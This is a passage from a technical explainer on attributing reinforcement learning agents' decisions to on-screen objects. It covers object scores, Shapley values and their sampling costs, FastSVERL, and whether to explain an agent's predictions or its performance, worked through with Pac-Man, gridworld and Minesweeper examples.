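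Squaring a change, as Greydanus and colleagues' score does, discards its sign. *STAR* (2026) uses a gradient method that preserves the sign by measuring movement along its original direction. This measure also works for removing objects. Suppose a robot plans to move 4 cm to the right. If removing a cup changes this to 8 cm, the squared change is 16, and movement in the original direction increases by 4 cm, so the cup was reducing the robot's movement. If removing the cup stops the robot, the squared change is again 16, but movement in the original direction decreases by 4 cm.

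### Can the action be rebuilt from the scores?

If a set of scores explains an agent's choice, we should be able to recover the choice from the scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) test this in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They score each object for every action and count the object as a vote for the action with its highest score. They then combine the votes using a simple rule that either ignores objects beyond a certain distance from the agent or gives distant objects less weight. *Agreement* is the proportion of observations in which the winning action is the one the agent took.

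In the corridor, the ghost scores −0.5 for left and −4 for right, so its scores favor moving left, away from it. The pellet's scores of 2.5 and 0 also favor left. The cherry scores 3 for both, so it favors neither. Together, the scores favor left, as they should. A map showing only the scores for left could not reveal these differences, because it omits how the objects affect the value of moving right.

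Chen and colleagues compared SARFA with plain occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, in several versions of Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. Occlusion had higher agreement in eight of ten comparisons, and SARFA led by 0.01 in the other two. In a simplified Pac-Man game whose input lists the objects' positions, occlusion reached 0.68 and SARFA 0.65 with the distance weighting, while occlusion reached 0.66 and SARFA 0.52 with the distance cut-off.

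Chen and colleagues applied occlusion to the outputs after the softmax, so the occlusion score was the same as SARFA's Δp. They report that this worked better than using the raw outputs. The comparison therefore supports measuring the choice between actions, not the original object score, but it suggests that the relevance term K added little and sometimes did harm. Near the end of a Pac-Man game, when little food was left, SARFA often linked nearby food to directions that the agent did not take. Chen and colleagues suspect that K had become dominant, but they could not explain why.

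The test also has limits, because agreement depends on the voting rule as well as on the scores. The Pac-Man figures include only votes from food, and each vote has equal weight before the adjustment for distance, regardless of the size of its score. A rule that ignored the network and headed for the nearest food might also predict many of the agent's moves. In the image version of Pac-Man, the best method reached an agreement of only 0.40, which could mean that the scores are poor or that no simple vote can reproduce the agent's decisions.

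Chen and colleagues also used agreement to follow an agent's training. They compared networks that won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of their games of simplified Pac-Man. Agreement for ghosts was almost as high in the network that never won as in the well-trained ones, but agreement for food was not. They conclude that the agent learned to avoid ghosts before it learned to collect food.

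## Is it enough to remove one object at a time, and what does it cost?

An object saliency map for k objects needs only k + 1 forward passes, one for each masked observation and one for the original, because every score compares a masked observation with the same original. A screen with 20 objects therefore takes 21 passes. Li and colleagues gave the number as 2k, which would be 40 for that screen, and considered it manageable because k is usually small and a trained network runs quickly.

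Greydanus and colleagues blur areas on a grid, which takes 256 masked passes and one unmasked pass whatever is on the screen. Removing objects takes far fewer passes if there are few objects, but the difference is smaller if every pellet counts as an object. A maze with 150 pellets, four ghosts and a cherry takes 156 passes, one of them unmasked.

### The bill for an episode

Timings by Huber and colleagues give a rough idea of what a pass costs. They moved a one-pixel black patch across the 84 by 84 input of an Atari DQN agent, which takes 7,056 masked passes. Each map took 10.94 seconds on their graphics card, or about 1.6 milliseconds per pass. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of episodes lasting 2,000 frames. At 1.6 milliseconds per pass, one such episode would cost:

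| Parts removed | Passes per frame | Passes per episode | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 objects | 21 | 42,000 | about 1 minute |
| 155 objects | 156 | 312,000 | about 8 minutes |
| 256 blurred areas | 257 | 514,000 | about 14 minutes |

Analysts can often save time by *batching*, which means running many masked observations through the network together. A graphics card can process many small images in parallel, so a batch of 21 may take little longer than a single image. Batching does not reduce the arithmetic, however, and a large network may use the card's full capacity on one input. If a driving model takes a second per input and gains nothing from batching, 20 objects take 21 seconds per decision, and 2,000 decisions take almost 12 hours.

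Filling in the removed area can take as long as running the network, or longer. When Huber and colleagues switched from black patches to blurred ones of the same radius, the time for a SARFA map rose from 12.05 to 23.70 seconds. Generating backgrounds is slower still. With m versions of the background for each of k objects, the analyst needs km generated pictures and km + 1 forward passes. For 20 objects, five versions each and two seconds per picture, generating the pictures alone takes 200 seconds for one decision.

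These figures all assume that the analyst removes one object at a time and puts it back before removing the next. This is enough only if the objects affect the prediction independently.

### Two ghosts in one corridor

Suppose that Ms. Pac-Man's best option is to go right, along a corridor with two ghosts in it, and that either ghost alone would block the way. The Q-value of going right is 2 with both ghosts in view. Removing either ghost leaves the Q-value at 2, so each ghost scores 2 − 2 = 0. Removing both raises it to 10, so the two ghosts together score 2 − 10 = −8.

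Each zero is accurate, because the prediction would be the same without that one ghost. But a reader who sees two blank ghosts on the map will probably conclude that the agent ignores ghosts. Li and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the agent that walked into a ghost missing from its map. A second threat in the same direction could also leave a ghost blank, and they do not report removing objects together to check.

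The opposite error occurs when two objects matter only in combination. In a game where a key opens a door, the Q-value of walking towards the key might be 10 if both are in view and 4 if either or both are missing. Removing either object lowers the Q-value by 6, so both get full credit for the same 6 and their scores add up to 12.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the two main types of interaction redundancy and synergy, and warns that they can easily obscure each other when many features interact. The ghosts are redundant, while the key and the door are synergistic. Sundar's sentence-writing program adds up the scores of single objects, which gives the wrong total in both cases. For the ghosts on the right, it would compute a total influence of 0, although their joint effect is −8.

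Adding one object at a time to an empty scene doesn't solve the problem. Each ghost would then score −8, for a total of −16, while the key and the door would both score 0. As Covert and colleagues point out, methods that add or remove one object at a time base each object's score on a single comparison, so they don't account for interactions between objects.

### Sharing the effect among the objects

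Lloyd Shapley devised the *Shapley value* in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the objects, and the proceeds are the change in the Q-value. Let v(S) be the Q-value of the chosen action when only the objects in the set S are visible. If the objects are added to an empty scene one at a time, each addition can change v(S). An object's Shapley value is the change when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

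For the two ghosts, A and B, there are only two orders:

| Order | Change when A appears | Change when B appears |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B, then A | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Average | −4 | −4 |

The two values add up to −8, the joint effect. The same calculation gives the key and the door 3 each, which adds up to 6. In general, for object i among k objects,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

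where S runs over every set of objects that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of objects in it. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the objects in S come before i. With two objects, both possible sets have a weight of ½, so φ_A = ½(2 − 10) + ½(2 − 2) = −4.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four properties, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

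- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the full scene and the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two objects that make the same difference to every set of other objects get the same value.
- **Null player:** an object that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a prediction is the sum of two parts, such as expected reward from food and from ghosts, an object's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

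According to Covert and colleagues, single removal also satisfies the last three, so the case for Shapley values over object scores depends on efficiency. They add that users may not always need efficiency. The *Banzhaf value*, for example, gives every set of other objects the same weight and does not satisfy efficiency. If three ghosts stood in the corridor and any one of them could block it, each would have a Shapley value of −2.67 and a Banzhaf value of −2. The Banzhaf values would add up to −6 rather than the joint effect of −8.

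A Shapley value is easy to misread as an object score. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) stresses that it is a feature's average contribution, which differs from the change in the prediction when that feature is removed. Ghost A has a Shapley value of −4, but removing it from this scene changes nothing. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same point about choosing a model's inputs, where a feature that adds no information once the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value.

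A reader also can't tell from the values what kind of interaction produced them. Two ghosts that independently lower the prediction by 4 would have the same Shapley values as the two in the corridor. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) describes this ambiguity in a model that rates reviews, where the Shapley values of "nice" and "good" don't show whether the model needs both words or whether one makes the other redundant.

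That paper compares Shapley values with *minimal sufficient subsets*, sets of features that are enough for the prediction and contain nothing unnecessary. In the corridor, either ghost alone is a minimal sufficient subset for the prediction of 2, whereas two independent ghosts would both be needed. Reporting object scores beside Shapley values also distinguishes these cases. A ghost with a Shapley value of −4 has an object score of 0 if the other ghost makes it redundant, −4 if the two act independently, and −8 if they matter only together.

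### From a million subsets to a few thousand

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every subset of the objects. There are 2ᵏ subsets of k objects, so each extra object doubles the time. Twenty objects have 1,048,576 subsets, so at 1.6 milliseconds per prediction, explaining one decision takes 28 minutes. Explaining every decision in a 2,000-frame episode takes 39 days.

*Collective eXplainable AI* gives a higher count, k·2ᵏ⁻¹ coalitions, or about 10.5 million for 20 objects, because it counts the sets separately for each object. Many of the comparisons use the same Q-values, so an analyst who stores them needs only 2ᵏ forward passes. Similarly, when removing one object at a time, storing the unmasked prediction reduces the number of passes from 2k to k + 1.

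The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random. The analyst adds the objects one by one in each sampled order, records the change each one makes, and averages each object's changes across the orders. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) notes that the same order can be used for every player, which here means every object. The empty and full scenes are the same in every order, so m orders of k objects take at most m(k − 1) + 2 forward passes. For 20 objects and 100 orders, that is 1,902 passes, or about 3 seconds.

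The estimates are right on average but vary with the orders sampled. A ghost in the corridor gets −8 from each order in which it comes before the other ghost and 0 from each order in which it comes after. The standard deviation is 4, so the standard error for m orders is 4/√m, or about 1.3 for 10 orders and 0.4 for 100. With 10 orders, there is a 34% chance that one ghost comes first at least seven times. That ghost would then score −5.6 or lower and the other −2.4 or higher, so one of two identical ghosts would appear more than twice as important as the other. Pairing each sampled order with its reverse would prevent this particular error, because each ghost would come first exactly half the time.

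*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses at most 10 orders at each position of its input, but warns that no small fixed number is enough for every problem. An inequality in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives a number that is always sufficient. To get all k values within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

m ≥ (2r²/ε²) · ln(2k/δ)

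orders, where r is the range of the predictions over all subsets. With 20 objects and predictions between 2 and 10, getting every value within 1 with 95% probability takes 856 orders, or 16,266 passes and about 26 seconds. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of orders. The formula allows for the worst case, so fewer orders will often do.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample of subsets. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) cites their finding that it needs fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

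### Groups and pairs

Treating several objects as one reduces the number of subsets. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that features can also be removed one group at a time. With one group for each of the six kinds of object that Li and colleagues detected in Ms. Pac-Man, exact Shapley values take only 64 passes. Removing all the ghosts together takes one extra pass and would reveal the −8 in the corridor, but not which ghosts were responsible.

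Grouping by kind would not put the key with the door. *Shapley Sets* (2023) instead groups features that interact in the model. Its example is the function f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each feature equals 1 in the case to be explained and averages 0 overall. The prediction is 3, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1. Yet changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of the same change to x₁. Grouping x₂ with x₃ gives x₁ a value of 1 and the pair a value of 2, which reflects this difference.

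An analyst who doesn't know which objects interact can test every pair. Write w_AB for the score from removing A and B together. Their interaction is

I_AB = w_AB − (w_A + w_B)

which is zero if the objects contribute independently. For the ghosts it is −8 − (0 + 0) = −8, so the single scores missed the whole effect. For the key and the door it is 6 − (6 + 6) = −6, so the single scores counted the effect twice. The sign alone does not distinguish redundancy from synergy. The analyst has to look at whether the joint score is larger or smaller in size than the sum.

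Twenty objects form 190 pairs, so testing every pair, every single object and the original takes 211 passes, fewer than the 257 for a grid of blurred areas. Testing pairs would be a sensible routine check on any object map in which a nearby threat scores zero, but it can miss larger combinations. If three ghosts are in the corridor, removing one or two of them leaves the way blocked, so all of those removals score zero. Testing every group of three adds 1,140 passes.

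### Emptier and stranger pictures

Removing more objects also makes the picture less like those the network was trained on. Removing one object leaves all the others in place, but adding objects in a random order starts from a scene with no objects, and on average about half of the others are still missing when a given object is added. If the list of objects includes Ms. Pac-Man, half of all subsets give a maze without a player. Always keeping her visible avoids those scenes, but a maze with no ghosts or pellets may be just as unfamiliar.

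Huber and colleagues found direct evidence that predictions for such scenes can be unreliable. Their agents sometimes gave a higher value to a fully covered screen than to the original, and some gave it a strongly negative value. Because of efficiency, any error in the prediction for the empty scene ends up in the objects' Shapley values. If the network wrongly predicted 14 instead of 10 for the empty corridor, each ghost's Shapley value would change from −4 to −6. The ghosts' single-removal scores would still be zero, because they don't use the prediction for the empty scene.

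Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, raise a related objection to earlier work that applied a standard Shapley software package to agents. The package treats features as independent, so it can combine values that never occur together. They propose averaging the prediction over situations that the agent really encounters and that match the visible features:

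v(S) = Σ p(s′ | visible features) · Q(s′,a)

where s′ runs over the possible observations and p is how often the agent meets each one, given what is visible.

This makes a removed ghost *unknown* instead of absent. Suppose that half of a set of otherwise identical observations have a ghost close by and a Q-value of 2, and the other half have it far away and a Q-value of 10. Hiding the ghost's position gives a prediction of 6. A ghost close by then scores 2 − 6 = −4, compared with −8 if it were deleted. The −4 is the effect of knowing where the ghost is, and the −8 is the effect of its being there. The average is also hard to calculate directly for game screens, since few recorded frames will match in everything except one object.

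### Learning to predict Shapley values

Sampling has to be repeated for every observation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which instead trains networks to learn the Shapley values for all the states an agent visits. FastSVERL can explain the probability of an action, the return the agent obtains, or the return it predicts. The last is closest to an object score.

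For action probabilities and predicted returns, it uses two networks. The first receives a state with some features replaced by a special "missing" value and learns to predict what the agent's own network outputs for the complete state, so the agent's network never has to process a masked input. Many different states look identical once features are hidden, so the first network's best prediction is the agent's average output over those states, which is the v(S) in the formula above.

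The second network takes a complete state and outputs a value φ̂ᵢ for every feature at once. Training reduces the average of

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ φ̂ᵢ )²

where ∅ is the empty set and i runs over the features in S. The values of any set of features should add up, as nearly as possible, to that set's effect. The average covers states the agent visits and randomly chosen subsets, with weights under which the true Shapley values give the best fit. A final correction shares out any remaining gap equally. If the network gave the two ghosts −3.6 and −4.0, the total would be 0.4 short of −8, and the correction would change the values to −3.8 and −4.2.

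Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could also compute the exact values. For explanations of the agent's actual return, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, so the typical error was less than 0.1. That is small, since returns in this game run from about −2 to 1. Errors were larger when the second network had to learn from the first network's estimates instead of exact ones.

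The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion possible states. For action probabilities, training stabilized after about 1.2 million updates of the first network and 0.7 million of the second. Exact values could not be computed, so this does not show that the learned values were correct. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that the second network may only have learned to explain the first network's approximations.

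After training, one forward pass gives the values for any state, so the average computation per explanation falls as the number of explanations grows. Sampling 100 orders of 36 features takes 3,502 passes per observation, so 1.9 million passes would explain about 540 observations. Each training update takes much more computation than one pass, since it processes a batch of states and adjusts the network. Training is therefore worthwhile only for explaining many thousands of decisions, and sampling is better for a few puzzling ones.

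In a separate test on grids of various sizes, adding states increased the amount of training, but adding features hardly changed it when the number of states stayed the same. This is a large improvement on computation that doubles with every feature. A variant of the method drops the first network and instead uses the agent's output for one randomly chosen matching state. It halved the total training time for action probabilities in the small Mastermind game and was as accurate as training with exact values of v(S). It saved little training time for explanations of the actual return.

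The method can also follow an agent that is still learning. With one or two updates of the explanation network for each update of the agent, errors rose sharply when the agent's play suddenly improved. With 10 or 50 updates, they stayed fairly low.

Beechey and Şimşek did not compare FastSVERL with sampling or other approximations, so we don't know how much computation it saves over those methods. Their test problems describe each state with a fixed list of numbers, not an image. To use the method on Ms. Pac-Man, an analyst could start from an object list such as OCAtari's, but would have to decide how to represent pellets that disappear during the game.

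## Does a change in predicted value explain what the agent does?

Object scores and Shapley values of the predicted return divide up a number the network outputs. Readers of a saliency map usually want to know something else, such as how much the ghost harms the agent or how much the agent gains by watching it. "The value of the ghost" can mean any of these quantities, which can differ in size and even in sign.

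### Four meanings of an object's value

In the corridor example, the network predicts 10 for going left and 8 for going right, so the agent goes left. With the ghost painted out, the predictions are 10.5 and 12. Assume for now that all four are accurate, so that they are also the returns the agent would really collect. The value of the ghost could then be:

- **The change in the network's output.** This is the object score, 10 − 10.5 = −0.5. It is the only one of the four that the method measures.
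- **The effect of the ghost's presence.** If the ghost were not in the maze at all, the agent would go right and collect 12. The ghost's presence therefore changes the return by 10 − 12 = −2.
- **The value of seeing the ghost.** Suppose the ghost is there, but the agent fails to see it for one step. The agent goes right, which is worth 8, when it could have had 10. Seeing the ghost is worth 10 − 8 = +2.
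- **The value of training with ghosts in view.** An agent that never saw ghosts during training might still have learned, from being caught, that the right-hand side is dangerous. It would go left and collect 10, so seeing ghosts in training would be worth nothing here. If ghosts rarely came from the right, it would have learned to go right, and seeing them would be worth +2.

The signs differ because −0.5 and −2 measure the effect of the ghost itself, while +2 measures the effect of having information about it. Similarly, a household is better off knowing about a fire, even though the fire harms it.

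The same calculation for the other objects shows how little the object score reveals about the value of seeing them:

| Object | Object score for "left" | Effect of its presence | Value of seeing it for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | +3 | 10 − 7 = +3 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Pellet | +2.5 | 10 − 8 = +2 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| Ghost | −0.5 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 8 = +2 |

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines two quantities that separate an object from information about it. The *value of information* is how much better the best possible agent could do by observing something before deciding. The *value of control* is how much better it could do if it could also set that thing.

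Suppose the ghost is in the corridor half the time. An agent that can see the ghost collects 10 when it is there and 12 when it is not, an average of 11. The best agent that can't see it always goes left and averages 10.25, so the value of information is 0.75. An agent that could banish the ghost would always collect 12, so the value of control is 1. Neither value can be negative. Both compare ideal agents, so they describe the decision problem and not any particular trained network.

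### When the object score comes close to the others

The object score equals the effect of the object's presence only when the painted picture matches what the game would draw without the object, the predictions for both pictures are accurate, and the agent chooses the same action either way. The last condition holds for the cherry but not for the ghost, whose removal changes the agent's action.

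When the best action changes, the score is too high because it is calculated for the original action, which the agent would no longer choose. For the ghost, the gap is 12 − 10.5 = 1.5, the value the agent would gain by switching to the right. An analyst can avoid this error by using only the state-value part of the score, V(s) − V(s_o).

"Without the ghost" means without this ghost at this moment. The network learned its predictions in a game where ghosts come back, so the predicted value of 12 includes the chance that a ghost turns up later.

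The value of seeing an object has no such link to its score. But an analyst can estimate it from the same forward passes. Write a_o for the action with the highest Q-value in the masked observation. Then

value of seeing o for one step = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_o)

Both Q-values come from the original picture, because the object really is there. If removing the object doesn't change the action, the result is zero, however large the object score. The formula assumes that an agent that can't see the ghost behaves as if there were none, which is only one way to handle missing information.

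To measure how much it helps an agent to see an object during training, we have to train a new agent without that object in view, because forward passes through the original agent can't measure this.

### The argument that predicted value misses performance

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues argued that attributing a value function to the features of a state explains neither how well the agent performs nor how it behaves. Their argument has four premises:

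1. A value function predicts the return of the agent's present policy, on the assumption that the agent will see every feature.
2. An agent that could not see some feature would probably act differently, which means following a different policy.
3. A different policy can earn a different return.
4. Attributions of the value function use only predictions for the present policy, and never evaluate the changed one.

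They conclude that such attributions "do not meaningfully relate to performance or behaviour". Two deliberately simple examples support this.

In the first, called Gridworld-A, an agent moves on a grid two squares wide and three high. It starts in the bottom row, and both squares in the top row are goals. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching a goal adds 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The best action is always north. The features are the agent's x and y coordinates.

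Take the bottom left square, where x = 1 and y = 1, and hide features by averaging the Q-value of going north over every square that matches what is still visible:

| Visible | Squares that match | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | (8 + 8 + 9 + 9)/4 = 8.5 |
| x | left column | (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 |
| y | bottom row | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 |
| x and y | bottom left | 8 |

Revealing y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is visible, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5 and that of x is 0. Yet an agent that could not see y would still go north and collect 8, so knowing the row does not affect its performance. The value of y is negative because the bottom row is further from the goal than the average square.

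The second example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the value of every position is 0. In one position, the agent must block because the opponent has two marks in a line. Hiding those two marks still leaves the predicted value at 0, and all nine squares get a Shapley value of zero.

Because most problems have neither a constant policy nor a constant value, Beechey and colleagues also compared attributions of value with attributions of performance on a randomly built grid with 80 states. The two differed persistently there too.

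The conclusion about performance follows from the premises, but the conclusion about behaviour is too strong for an agent such as DQN, which chooses actions by comparing Q-values. Both examples use a single value and leave out the values of the alternatives. In Gridworld-A, the best alternative to going north is worth 7 in the bottom row and 8 in the middle row, so the action margin is 1 in every square and the y coordinate contributes nothing to it. In the tic-tac-toe position, blocking is worth 0 and every other move is worth −1, so the margin is 1. In a position without the threat, where several moves lead to a draw, the margin is 0. The margin gives the sensible answer in both examples, although it still does not measure performance.

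The second premise also needs care when it is applied to painting, because it concerns a feature that is present but that the agent can't see. Painting over a ghost instead gives the network a picture with no ghost, and the agent's usual policy is the right one for that picture. The object score can therefore still be a rough estimate of how the ghost's presence affects the return. But the argument does show that it is wrong to read −0.5 as meaning that the agent would do better without seeing the ghost.

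### Measuring performance instead

Beechey and colleagues propose hiding features from the *agent*, letting it act, and measuring the return it collects. Shapley values then divide the change in return among the features. They call the general framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning).

The method has to define what an agent does when it sees only some features. A trained policy gives no answer, so Beechey and colleagues average the policy's own choices over the states that match what is visible:

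π_S(a) = Σ p(s′ | features in S) · π(a | s′)

Here S is the set of visible features, π(a | s′) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s′, and p is how often the agent is in s′, given the visible features. Beechey and colleagues prove in their 2025 framework that, among all policies that use only those features, this one is closest to the original by mean squared error. They reject retraining the agent with fewer features, because the retrained agent solves a different problem and may behave differently for that reason alone. They also reject replacing hidden features with a special "missing" value, because that value has no learned meaning for a network that wasn't trained on it.

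In a *local* explanation, the agent follows π_S only in the state under study and its normal policy everywhere else:

v_local(S) = expected return from s, using π_S in s and π in all other states

In a *global* explanation, the agent follows π_S in every state. This shows which features matter for the task as a whole, while the local version shows which ones matter for a single decision. The global method averages the results over the states the agent visits to get one number per feature.

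The 2025 framework illustrates the calculation with a grid of five squares. Square 2 is east of square 1, and squares 3 and 4 and the goal lie in a line north of square 2. The correct action is east in square 1 and north in squares 2, 3 and 4. The agent starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it visits squares 2, 3 and 4 twice as often as square 1. With nothing visible, it therefore goes north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7.

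If the agent goes north from square 1, it hits a wall and wastes a step. With nothing visible, it needs seven tries on average to leave square 1. It loses 7 on those tries and then collects 7 from square 2, so its average return is 0.

| Visible in square 1 | Probability of going east | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/7 | 0 |
| y | 1/3 | 4 |
| x | 1 | 6 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 |

The Shapley value of x is ½[(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 4, and that of y is ½[(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)] = 2. Attributing the predicted return in the same square gives about −1.2 for x and −0.5 for y. These values are negative because square 1 is the furthest from the goal. As with the ghost, seeing the coordinates lowers the predicted return, even though the information is useful to the agent.

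If the agent can't see either coordinate in any square, its return from square 1 falls further, from 0 to −0.5, because it also wastes steps in squares 2, 3 and 4.

Information can also reduce performance. In square 2, an agent that sees only y can narrow its position to square 1 or 2, which lowers its probability of going north from 6/7 to 2/3. The return drops from 6.83 to 6.5, and y has a Shapley value of about −0.17. This can't happen in the table of corridor objects above, because there the agent sees everything else and already takes the best action, whereas Shapley values also count situations in which other features are missing.

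The largest test in the 2023 paper was Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board with two hidden mines, which has about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, one opened square contributed far more to performance than any other. Several squares revealed where the first mine was, but only this one settled where the second was. Attributions of the predicted return, described in the 2025 paper, were instead positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones, since a board with more open squares is usually safer. A player would learn little from these values about which clue the agent needs.

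For the corridor ghost, the way an agent copes with missing information changes the answer. Suppose again that the ghost is present in half of all observations that are otherwise identical:

| What the agent does when it can't see the ghost | Action | Return | Value of seeing the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if there were none | right | 8 | +2 |
| Averages its own choices over matching observations | left half the time | 9 | +1 |
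| Follows a policy trained without sight of it | left | 10 | 0 |

The middle row shows the change from hiding the ghost alone, not a full Shapley value. None of the three rows is the only correct answer. The first best matches a sensor that fails silently, while the last would matter to a developer deciding whether to install the sensor.

Measuring performance takes more computation than comparing predictions. The analyst has to continue the game from each state, usually many times, and estimate which states match any given set of visible features. FastSVERL, a learned approximation by Beechey and Şimşek, is meant to reduce this computation.

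### Should hidden features keep to situations that occur?

The averaging above uses only states that the agent really visits. Researchers call this *on-manifold* removal, where the manifold is the set of inputs that can actually occur. *Off-manifold* removal keeps the visible features and fills in the hidden ones from randomly chosen inputs, whether or not the two fit together. For a model f,

v_on(S) = average of f(x′) over inputs x′ that share the features in S

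v_off(S) = average of f(features in S from x, the rest from a random x′)

If the features are independent, the two agree.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared them on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each example had 20 numbers. In 99% of the examples, all 20 were close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank the first five numbers highest.

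A quarter of the off-manifold explanations failed when the data had very little noise, and two thirds failed when it had the most. The on-manifold error rate was far lower. The explanation method had created outliers by mixing numbers from different examples, and the model was responding to those outliers.

On-manifold removal has the opposite weakness, because it can credit a feature that the model never uses. In the earlier example of the car that follows road signs, each sign also gives a distance. The sign at the first junction has a right arrow and "10 miles", and the sign at the second has a left arrow and "2 miles". If the car ignores the distances, the arrow at the first junction should get the full credit of 0.5 for the right turn. On-manifold removal gives 0.25 to the arrow and 0.25 to the distance, because "10 miles" is enough to identify the sign and so the turn.

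This would be a serious drawback when explaining the Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. An on-manifold method could attribute decisions to the ball when the network bases them on the paddle, which would hide the fault.

Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, so features that make no difference are rare. They add that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. Both points are fair, but in Pong the analyst needs to know *how much* the network uses each object, and sharing the credit between the objects obscures this.

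This disagreement also exists outside reinforcement learning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two opposing recommendations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour setting a feature to a new value in almost all cases, because averaging over matching data confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer averaging for managing risk, because setting a feature tests the model on inputs that never arise. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both methods, since averaging requires a model of how the features are related and setting a feature takes the model outside its data.

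Changing the feature directly is the better way to find faults in an agent, provided the result is a believable input. Painting over one ghost can change the feature directly and still leave a believable input.

Frye and colleagues also found a case in which removing inputs from a trained model gave results that agreed with retraining without them. They trained a model on ten yes-or-no facts about people's use of other drugs to predict whether those people had taken LSD, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those facts. The average gain in accuracy from adding each fact agreed with its on-manifold Shapley value in the original model.

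When applied to an agent, however, this result is about retraining the *predictor*, not the agent. In Gridworld-A, a predictor trained without the y coordinate would output 8.5 in the bottom row, which is 0.5 too high. An agent trained without the y coordinate would still go north and collect 8.

### Is the prediction worth explaining anyway?

The 2025 framework is kinder to predictions than the 2023 paper. It names three things that someone might want to explain about an agent: its *behaviour*, meaning the actions it takes; the *outcomes* of that behaviour, such as the return it collects; and *predictions* of those outcomes, by the agent or by an observer. At the first road sign, the on-manifold Shapley values for the three are:

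| Target | Arrow (right) | Distance (10 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return collected | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign has no effect on the return, because both roads are equally long. But it shows that the car is still far from its destination, which lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8.

A game of Mastermind with two-letter codes made up of As and Bs is a closer parallel to the ghost. The hidden code is AB, and the agent first guesses AA. The reply is that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue has a negative value for the prediction, because a reply of "none" would have left only BB, but a positive value for the outcome, because the agent needs it to choose a good second guess.

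In this scheme, an object score explains a prediction. This is useful because someone supervising an agent may want to know why its predicted return has suddenly dropped, and identifying the objects responsible answers that question even if they don't affect the next action. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explains predictions. It attributes the critic's output to the features of the state, with on-manifold and off-manifold versions.

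Predictions can also be informative about behaviour. In a dice game from the 2025 framework, the agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either or both. After each decision the game ends with probability one half, and the agent wins if the total is at least 10. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a Shapley value of −0.22 for the predicted return and the 6 has +0.23. The best policy re-rolls the 3 and keeps the 6. In every state of this game, a die has a negative Shapley value exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

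The match is so good because the agent can re-roll each die separately, so a die that lowers the prediction is worth re-rolling. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent can't replace a ghost, so the sign of a ghost's score doesn't indicate the best action in the same way.

A feature's effect on the agent's behaviour can also differ from its effect on the return. In another grid from the 2023 paper, the x coordinate contributed more than y to the probability of the best action in one square. But x also made the worst action more likely, and the two coordinates contributed equally to the return.

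Researchers can choose the right target and still misinterpret the results. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why one coordinate of a taxi contributed more to its performance than the other. They report in the 2025 paper that they had accidentally swapped the two values. The mistaken explanation sounded reasonable because it covered only some of the combinations of features that a Shapley value averages over.

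The researchers handled a puzzling result in Minesweeper better. Two unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for performance, and the researchers guessed that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They then computed attributions for the probability of opening each square, and the results supported the guess.

### When the value network is wrong

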